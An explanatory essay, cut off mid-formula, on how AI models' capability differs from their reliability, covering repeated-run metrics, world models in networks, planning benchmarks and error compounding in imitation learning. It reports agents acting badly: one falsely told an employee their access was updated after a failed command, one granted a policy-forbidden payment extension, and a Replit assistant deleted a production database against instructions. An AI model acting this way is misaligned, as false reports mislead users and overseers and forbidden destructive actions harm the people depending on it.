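# Capability and reliability in large predictive models

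## What capability and dependability mean

A large predictive model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that developers first train to predict the next piece of data, usually text, from what came before. Language models such as GPT and Claude start this way, and people now use them to write software, solve mathematical problems and handle customers' requests. Capability is what such a model can do at least some of the time, under favourable conditions. Reliability is how consistently it does those things across repeated attempts and changed conditions. Dependability, a wider notion from engineering, is justified trust in a system, which requires reliability, bounded harm and known limits. Whether capability brings reliability and dependability with it is disputed, and the answer depends partly on how people build these models.

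### From prediction to action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

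During training, the software computes a penalty called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the text. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. If the model had given the correct token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. The software averages the loss over many positions, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer at each position is the next token in the text. Achieving a low loss takes more than grammar. To give "2" a high probability after "The square root of 4 is", the weights have to encode a little arithmetic.

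To generate text, the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Always taking the most likely token produces generic, repetitive text, so most systems keep some randomness. Two runs from the same prompt can produce very different texts because a different token early on changes the input to every later step.

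Prediction training produces a model that continues text, and post-training makes it usable. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses. Then people choose the better response from each of many pairs, and developers use reward-based training to make the preferred kind more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, describes a further method for mathematics and code, where developers reward answers they can verify are correct. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) cites evidence that many of a model's capabilities come from the prediction stage, and that common forms of post-training mainly raise the chance of a useful output on the first try. If that is right, much of what developers announce as new capability is improved reliability.

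A model becomes an agent when developers put it in a loop with tools. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, reads some of the model's output as commands to do things like search, run code or change a record. The scaffold carries out the command, adds the result to the input and calls the model again, until the task ends or some limit stops it. The model is still producing tokens, but a badly chosen one can now cause a wrong action, such as refunding the wrong customer, rather than just a wrong word in an essay.

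### What can happen and what happens nearly every time

A model has a capability if it can do a task at all, so one success is enough to prove it. For example, if a model finds a proof of a theorem on its hundredth attempt, and a proof checker accepts it, then the model can prove that theorem, despite the ninety-nine failures.

Reliability, unlike capability, means succeeding at a task nearly every time under stated conditions. One success is almost no evidence of reliability, and even ten in a row are weak evidence, since an agent that fails one run in five will pass ten straight runs about 11% of the time. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. They treat average benchmark accuracy as a measure of capability only. They also hold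 that a change to the prompt, the model or a tool invalidates the evidence for the affected parts, so testers have to check those parts again.

Three measures quantify the difference. Ordinary accuracy, the chance that a single run succeeds, is called pass@1. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is pass@k. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. A programmer with a good test suite can try many solutions and keep one that works, so pass@k suits that job. Pass^k is more relevant to a customer-service desk, which has to get every request right.

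Two imaginary agents attempt the same 100 tasks repeatedly. Agent A always solves the same 60 tasks and never solves the other 40. Agent B has a 0.6 chance of solving each task, independently on every run. Both have an average accuracy of 60%.

| Runs (k) | A: pass@k | A: pass^k | B: pass@k | B: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 84% | 36% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | 97.4% | 13.0% |
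| 8 | 60% | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |

For agent B, the values in the last row are 1 − 0.4⁸ and 0.6⁸. These two agents are the extreme cases. If runs are independent, any agent that averages 60% has a pass^8 between 1.7% and 60% and a pass@8 between 60% and 99.9%, so accuracy alone only loosely constrains how an agent performs over repeated runs.

Which agent is more useful depends on the work. An employer who learns which 60 tasks agent A can do can assign it those and give the other 40 to people. Agent B is more useful when a checker can recognise a good result and failed attempts do no damage, but when the result of every run matters, it needs supervision on every task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of accuracy, which does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random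 at the same rate.

Nobody knows a real agent's true probability of success, so testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, C(c, k)/C(n, k), and average this over the tasks. For pass@k they use the share of groups with at least one success. Six successes in ten runs give a pass^2 of 15/45, or 33%, and a pass@2 of 87%. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), the gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions that an agent can produce, but not consistently. The paper also warns against treating pass@k as a limit on what further training could achieve.

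Two real models come close to agents A and B. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a set of 507 simulated business tasks such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A program plays the customer, and automatic checks compare the final state of the company's records with the required state. Each model attempted each task twenty times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, were practically tied on accuracy, at 58.3% and 57.4%. But GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks in all twenty runs, 147 in none, and 129 in some runs but not others. Kimi-K3 solved 68 in all twenty, 31 in none, and 408 in some. Kimi-K3 therefore ranks above GPT-6 Astra on pass@20, where its 93.9% was the highest of all the models tested, but below it on pass^20.

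### The engineering vocabulary

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or presumed cause, of an error. Faults can lie dormant without producing errors, and many errors stay inside the system without causing a failure.

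One of the Thinkingbox runs illustrates the chain. A simulated insurance customer asked for more time to pay $210. The agent looked up the customer's history and found two payment arrangements in the past twelve months, the maximum under the company's policy, but granted a third. The failure was the forbidden extension. The error came earlier, when an extension became the agent's next step despite the record it had just retrieved. The fault is much harder to find. In a conventional program, an engineer would look for the defective line of code. Here the possible sources include the weights, the wording of the policy and an unlucky draw during sampling, and it may be impossible to pick one.

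Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish solid faults, which engineers can reproduce at will, from elusive faults, which they cannot reproduce systematically. Agent A's failures on its forty hopeless tasks seem to come from solid faults and agent B's failures from elusive ones, so trying again helps only agent B.

Their taxonomy divides dependability into five attributes: availability (readiness for correct service), reliability (continuity of correct service), safety (the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment), integrity, and maintainability. These attributes can conflict. For example, an agent that declines every request is perfectly safe but never available. The 2004 definition of reliability is also stricter than the one common in research on AI agents, because a system that fails every time has no correct service to continue and so cannot be reliable. Rabanser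 and colleagues allow that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits, and in that sense agent A is reliable but only modestly capable.

The taxonomy defines dependability in two ways. The original definition is the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". The alternative is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, which gives a test that a system can pass or fail. What is acceptable depends on the use. A failure rate that hardly matters for first drafts of emails would be unacceptable in aviation, where the American regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The taxonomy also defines trust as "accepted dependence". People may accept dependence without thinking or because they have no alternative, so much trust is not justified.

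### Two meanings of control

"Control" can mean either the system's control of outcomes or people's control of the system. Control of outcomes is the system's ability to bring about a wanted state and maintain it by acting, observing the result and correcting. A thermostat has a little of this ability. People's control of the system is its steerability, meaning how far they can determine what it does through instructions and training.

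Most of the failures that Li and colleagues recorded were failures to control outcomes. On average across 14 models, about 80% of failed runs contained a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. They checked for this category first when sorting failures, so some of these runs had other problems too. In one run, an employee with read-only access to an application needed write access, and the agent's command to grant it returned an error. The agent should have revoked the old access, granted and verified the new level, and opened a support ticket. It did none of this and told the employee that the access was updated.

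Steerability can fail even when all of an agent's commands work. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. In the insurance run, too, every command executed properly, but the written policy ruled out what the agent did. An agent can improve at the first kind of control without improving at the second. This is the more worrying combination, because an agent that is good at getting results will get further with the wrong ones. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, "loss of control" refers to people losing control, in scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

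### Two expectations

Some people expect reliability to follow once capability is high enough, and arithmetic partly supports this. As accuracy approaches 100%, pass^k must approach it too. At 99.9% accuracy, even an agent of type B would pass eight runs in a row 99.2% of the time. Results on easy tasks also support the expectation. Li and colleagues ran several models five times on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming problems. GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 94.8% and solved 94.5% of the problems in all five runs. If its failures had been spread evenly over the problems, it would have solved only about 76% of them in all five runs. So nearly all of its failures fell on the same few problems each time. However, these problems are short and public, and they may have been in the models' training data.

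The opposing expectation is that reliability is a separate property that needs its own work. Rabanser and colleagues write, "Improving capability does not automatically improve reliability". They scored 15 models on 12 reliability metrics and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Part of this separation is by design, since they chose metrics that do not depend on accuracy. Properties defined separately can still rise together in practice, as height and weight do in children.

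The Thinkingbox results give some support to both expectations. Capability clearly helps, since Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, had both the highest accuracy and the most tasks solved in all twenty runs, and no model with an accuracy below 15% solved any task every time. Yet GPT-5.4 was more accurate than GPT-6 Astra, 65.4% against 58.3%, and solved only 128 tasks every time, while GPT-6 Astra solved 231. The first expectation does not readily explain that difference. It implies that the gap between pass@1 and pass^k should close as accuracy rises, on long and unfamiliar tasks as well as on short ones. The second implies that equally accurate models will continue to differ widely, and that the gap will close only where developers work on it. The two are hard to test separately because developers always post-train their models, which already raises first-try success, whatever they call the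 work.

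## Planning and world models learned from prediction

If many of a model's capabilities come from the prediction stage, then learning to predict the next token must teach a network more than which words tend to follow which. The usual explanation is that the best way to predict data is to represent the process that produced it. For example, the legal next moves in a chess game depend on where the pieces stand, but a written record of the first thirty moves never states the position. There are far too many possible games for a network to store them all. A network that works out the position from the moves can handle games that were not in its training data, and so achieves a lower loss.

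Researchers call an internal representation of this kind a world model, although *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers quite different things, including learned simulators and video generators. To plan, a network needs two kinds of world model, one representing the current state, such as the position on the board, and the other representing the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state.

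Training rewards a world model only as far as it improves prediction. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved that a network has fully recovered a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules if, in every situation, it gives a positive probability to exactly the tokens that can legally come next. Nearly perfect prediction guarantees much less, which they illustrated with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, and in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, ignoring the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full. Accurate prediction alone therefore cannot show whether a network has a world model, so researchers have to look inside the network or test it on something other than its training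 task.

### A board inside a network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and every move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that players can fill. The data contained neither the rules nor any picture of a board. After the network had trained on 20 million random legal games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any game that opened on one particular square, which removed a quarter of the possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

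They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. As a network processes its input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small second network that researchers train to predict some fact from those numbers. At the best layer, their probes made errors on only 1.7% of squares when classifying each as black, white or empty. The same probes made errors on about 26% when applied to an untrained copy of the network.

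A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so the most important experiment tested whether the network used its representation of the board. The researchers adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a changed disc on one square, ran the rest of the network, and checked whether its predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network's predictions were therefore based on the board it represented, even when that board was unlike anything in its training data.

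The original probes had to be fairly complex, which left some doubt about how much of the board layout they were computing themselves instead of reading from the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reduced that doubt by showing that a linear probe is enough if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

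### A rhyme chosen in advance

Othello-GPT was a toy model built for the experiment, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They built a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million "features". Each feature tends to become active for a recognisable concept, such as a particular word or a rhyming sound. They used this model to trace which features contributed to a given output. Because the replacement is imperfect, they then tested each explanation by suppressing or adding features in Claude itself.

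Researchers asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line, about a carrot, ended in "grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the first word of the new line, which suggests that Claude planned the rhyme in advance rather than looking for one at the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that led up to "habit". Steering at other positions had no such effect. In 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers added the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. For example, a poem about moonlight gained the line "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

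The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted comparison phrases, which helps explain the "like" in the middle of the line. This is planning, though a modest form of it, because the model represents the target word before producing the words that lead to it.

It is unclear how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. They could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in all three, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information to produce the rhyme. *What's the plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models. These results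 may be compatible, because a strong artificial signal can change the output of a model that normally produces its rhyme another way, for instance by using the first line directly.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, counting something as planning only if one representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a feature for "accountant" might help cause a model to write both "accountant" and the "an" before it, rather than "a". Some models meet this standard in simple cases. When writing couplets, they often pick out the rhyme early, but planning over longer stretches is rare, even in large models.

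### What long-range competence requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent with a certain breadth of competence must contain a world model.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state, the rules never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. A goal is a series of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, and the number of sub-goals is its depth, n. An agent is competent if, on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. For example, δ = 0.1 means at least 90% of the best achievable success rate.

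Under these assumptions, the agent's choices alone are enough to reconstruct the dynamics. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. With its first action, the agent commits to the door opening either at most k times in 100 pulls or more than k times. A competent agent chooses the likelier outcome. If its choice switches when k is about 30, the probability is about 0.3, and the agent's behaviour must contain that information.

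For an event with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 10,001 must have a good model, since the error is at most 0.022. Richens and colleagues proved that this does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate results, because an agent can be optimal at every one-step goal and reveal nothing about the dynamics.

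The formula's guarantee is less useful for rare events. With P = 0.001, depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is 0.0047, almost five times the probability. An agent could meet the competence condition and still have no useful estimate of how likely a one-in-a-thousand accident is, even though such accidents are often what matters for dependability.

The theorem shows that broad competence requires a world model, but not that a world model produces competence. Richens and colleagues note that they prove the model is encoded in the agent's choices, but do not show that the agent uses it to plan. They add that an agent could learn a good model and still do badly because of planning errors. An agent with an accurate model can also fail by misjudging its current state.

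The assumptions are demanding too, although the result seems to hold when some of them are violated. In a simulated world with 20 states, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, yet the researchers still recovered the world's dynamics from them with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random. But applying any version to a commercial language model would first require showing that the model meets the competence condition, and whether it does is roughly the question in dispute.

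### Good predictions from bad maps

In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some variation, and a third from random routes. Nearly 100% of the turns the networks predicted were valid. For pairs of places not in the training data, the first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

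The researchers then drew the street map implied by the routes that the random-walk network produced. It contained streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They also added random mistakes to correct routes, at the same rate as the network made them. The map drawn from those routes looked far closer to Manhattan, so occasional mistakes did not seem to explain the errors in the network's map.

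The shortest-route network handled detours poorly. Replacing 1% of the turns with other legal turns reduced its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk network did much better, with 97% of its routes valid when half the turns were detours and 74% when three-quarters were.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and found that they encoded a good map. They could reliably read the taxi's current position from the activations for 99.6% of intersections, and a probe could predict where a legal turn would lead in 89.2% of cases. When they edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, the network usually chose a turn that was correct for the new position.

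The network sometimes lost track of its current intersection. It represented more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their codes overlapped. Rides in training started about 9 moves from their destination, while the typical distance in the test was 32. On long rides still far from the destination, the signal for the current position weakened, and the code for another intersection could overpower it. The network then chose a turn that was legal only at that other intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which removed about two-thirds of the failures.

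The two networks trained on shortest routes do have poor maps, so the original criticism holds for them. In the first, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections, and their probe followed streets correctly only 23.5% of the time. The random-walk network has a reliability problem instead, because it contains the right information but fails to apply it under unfamiliar conditions.

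Training data seems to account for much of the difference. Random walks cover streets and situations that efficient routes avoid. The random-walk network also had far more data, 91 million sequences against 2.9 million, but quantity is probably not the whole explanation, because the network trained on 31 million sequences of varied shortest routes handled detours no better than the one trained on 2.9 million.

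A second study tested whether a network that predicts well also learns the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fit those predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula in each of five samples, and never Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities did recover Newton's law, which shows that it was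 possible to pass the test.

This is strong evidence that the network had not learned Newtonian mechanics, but weaker evidence that it had learned nothing general. Kepler predicted orbits accurately using ellipses, without a law of force, and a network that only has to predict positions does not need one either. In the same paper, the researchers trained Othello networks further to reproduce the board. The reproduced boards often had errors but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board, which suggests that prediction training had preserved as much of the board as the next move required. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in the taxi network, which represented intersections with the same legal turns similarly. They consider this useful, because confusing two such intersections does no immediate harm.

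### Planning benchmarks

The clearest measurements of planning in full-size language models come from puzzles in which a program can check every step. In Blocksworld, the model must rearrange stacks of blocks into a required pattern, moving one block at a time. PlanBench, a widely used collection of such problems, also includes Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with uninformative names for the actions and conditions. A system that works from the structure of the problem should do equally well on both.

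*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) notes that early language models struggled even with short plans, and that some could not solve a single problem once its terms were renamed. Recent scores are far higher but vary unexpectedly between models. A 2026 revision of *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, working unaided, solved 97.0% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, while GPT-5.4 solved only 33.3%. Over four PlanBench tests, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% and the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. The smaller model's higher score suggests that GPT-5.4's result depended heavily on how the test ran it. The grading was also loose, since another language model compared each plan with a reference answer.

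PlanBench is also too easy to separate the best models, because its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Corrêa and colleagues therefore wrote 360 new problems across eight types of puzzle, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, and checked every plan with validation software. They gave the models no tools. For comparison, they ran conventional planning programs with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The strongest of these programs was Scorpion Maidu, which had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

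| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Language models can now plan, though conventional planning programs use far less computation and often need only seconds on one processor core. Replacing the names in the puzzles with random ones still lowers the score of every model that could solve any problems, but the loss shrinks from 41% for DeepSeek-R1 to 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Familiarity partly explains Gemini's small loss, since its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight puzzles despite the random names. But it never recognised the other four, and on those it solved only seven fewer problems in total than it did with the original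 names.

Some results are still weaker. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the terms in Blocksworld step by step, leaving every optimal plan unchanged. The language model they tested produced valid plans 67.5% of the time with no renaming, but only 40.0% of the time with complete renaming. It never declined to answer, but produced more malformed or impossible actions.

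Prediction training does not account for all of this progress. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the problems set by Corrêa and colleagues, and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the jump largely to training aimed at reasoning. Prediction may have given models like GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 the knowledge that planning draws on, but they made little use of it on these tasks.

### New mathematics and physics

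In 2026, models went beyond puzzles with known solution methods and produced new results. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists several important open mathematical problems that AI agents solved. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, with a formal proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. Agents also disproved the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. They proved the "dying percolation conjecture", that a random network of links has no infinite connected cluster at the exact threshold where one is about to form. Some of the people prompting the agents had no formal mathematical training.

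These results rule out the crudest version of the view that models only repeat what they have read, because the solution to an open problem can't be copied from existing text. But each result is a single success, often confirmed by a proof checker, so the failure rate is unknown.

Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished physics calculations from specialists, each with a numerical answer that is hard to guess. A leading expert in the right field could typically do one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Without the web it got 46. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. The one problem it missed with web access was to find an equation that generates a given curve, which no other model solved either.

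The problems are described as "turn-the-crank" research, which uses known techniques to extend a known result. Finding the right technique and adapting it is still demanding. For a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, the weaker models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found a published paper that solved the five-dimensional version, but they used its formulas without making the necessary change.

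Each agent attempted each problem only once with the web and once without, so the benchmark provides little evidence about consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems in each condition, but the two sets of problems differed, which hints at some variation even among the top-scoring agents.

*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores on a different set of physics problems. Five models completed 49% to 68% of problems that required deriving published results, and 19% to 74% of problems where the theoretical conditions had changed and no reference material was provided. The two benchmarks are hard to compare because PHYRD used scoring guides for the parts of each problem, while TheoPhysEval checked only final answers. The faults that persisted in PHYRD included conceptual errors and missing arguments, which a test of final answers can fail to detect.

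Chandra and colleagues do not think autonomous physics has arrived. In their experience, agents are poor at replacing an intractable question with an easier one that is just as interesting, and they tend to propose new problems about dull details. The researchers acknowledge that these are impressions, and others may have had different experiences.

### The dispute over understanding

People disagree about whether any of this amounts to understanding. The Othello and taxi networks both used internal representations of their worlds, and editing those representations changed their behaviour in the predicted way. It is therefore now hard to argue that these networks learn only "surface statistics", a long list of memorised correlations with no model of what produced them. When Li, Hopkins and colleagues published the Othello experiment, the sceptical view was that such correlations might explain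 good performance.

A more careful form of scepticism is still defensible. In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues propose judging a model by what it does with a small amount of data on a new task. If it has learned how a world works, it should treat two descriptions of the same situation alike and distinguish situations that differ. By this standard, the orbit network would have shown evidence of understanding if it had applied a single law of gravity to every sample. The taxi study tested the first requirement on commercial models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4, then a leading model, solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating completely, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on whether it accepted the same further statements after two equivalent sets of clues.

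Beckmann and colleagues look for evidence inside the network, using two conditions from the philosophical literature on representation: the internal structure must match the structure of the world, and the system must use that match in what it does. The random-walk taxi network meets both. They argue that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a network with a bad map from one that uses a good map incorrectly. The orbit study raises the opposite concern, that internal structure may not reveal how a model behaves on new data.

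The taxi network supports both objections. Its behaviour misled outside observers about what it contained. It also shows that a network may not use the right structure when conditions change, even if a probe can recover that structure.

Some mechanisms fit neither picture well. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the total is near 92, while another uses a memorised table to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. These pathways could reasonably be called a pair of tricks, but their use isn't limited to explicit sums. One of the table's features is also active when Claude predicts the next time in a column of astronomical measurements, or the year of a journal volume from its number.

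Part of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. If it includes correctly applying what one has learned in unfamiliar conditions, an unreliable model understands imperfectly by definition, but if it requires only an accurate representation that the system uses, a model can understand its world and still fail in it. The practical disagreement is about how to fix failures. A network that fails because it lacks a model of the world has to learn something new before it improves. If it is misapplying a sound model, better access to what it has already learned should help, as it did for the taxi network when researchers strengthened its representation of its position.

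## Why predicting well is not the same as acting well

In the taxi study, even occasional detours led one network to produce many more invalid routes. A predictive model that acts can cause such detours itself. During prediction training, if the model gives the correct word a low probability, the loss goes up, but the software still supplies the correct word before the model predicts the next one. An agent that opens the wrong file, however, has to continue from that file's contents. A low loss therefore shows that a model performs well on sequences other people produced, but an agent works in sequences it partly produces itself.

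### How small errors compound

Imitation learning trains a system, the learner, to copy an expert from records of what the expert did. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary prediction, where the input is a situation and the correct answer is the expert's action. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much a small prediction error can worsen the learner's performance once it acts alone. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates their argument and then revises it.

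Suppose a task takes T steps, each bad step adds at most 1 to the loss, and the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction e of steps, measured in situations the expert reached. If a mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be at most eT, or 0.1 when e = 0.001 and T = 100.

A mistake can put the learner in a situation the expert never faced. Recordings of a careful driver, for instance, never show a car with two wheels on the verge. The error rate e of 0.1% does not cover such situations, and in the worst case the learner does the wrong thing at every remaining step. Over a run of T = 100 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most eT, or 0.1, and the loss after a mistake is at most T, or 100. The expected loss is therefore at most eT² = 10, a hundred times eT. A finer count, which allows for the fact that later mistakes leave fewer steps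 to go wrong, gives about 5. If the task becomes twice as long and e stays the same, eT doubles and the bound quadruples.

Ross and Bagnell also showed that a task with only three states is enough to produce the square, so it is not just a result of loose arithmetic. It is still a worst case. On a wide, straight road, a learner that drifts a little may still see situations much like the ones it trained on, and its loss will then stay near 0.1.

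### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner first trains on the expert's runs. Then it acts, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner trains again on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. Expert and learner can share control while collecting the data, which *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes as π = βπ* + (1 − β)π̂, where π* is the expert's way of choosing actions, π̂ is the learner's, and β is the expert's share.

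After a few rounds, the data include examples of steering the car back onto the road from the verge. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a 3D racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. It outperformed earlier methods on both.

How much DAgger helps depends on μ, the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The loss is then at most about μeT, where e is now the error rate in situations that the learner reaches. If the expert can always recover with an added loss of 2, the bound in the example is 0.2 instead of 10. If even the expert can't recover from some mistakes, such as driving off a cliff, μ can be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 10.

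DAgger also needs an expert who will label situations on demand, which is often too expensive or impossible. This is partly why behaviour cloning is still so common, and why it matters whether its quadratic penalty is unavoidable.

### When the quadratic penalty disappears

Foster, Block and Misra showed that this quadratic growth in loss is often avoidable, even without DAgger. The older argument multiplies the error rate per step by the run length T twice, once to bound the chance of any mistake in a run and once to account for the damage that follows. The first multiplication can greatly overestimate the chance of a mistake. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100-step runs, 10% of runs could contain one mistake each, and the average loss could be as high as 10. But the learner could also get every step wrong in 0.1% of runs and make no mistakes in the rest, in which case the average loss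 is at most 0.1.

Their analysis therefore bounds the chance of a mistake anywhere in a run directly. It applies to learners that train with the logarithmic loss, the same loss that language models use. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the expected loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

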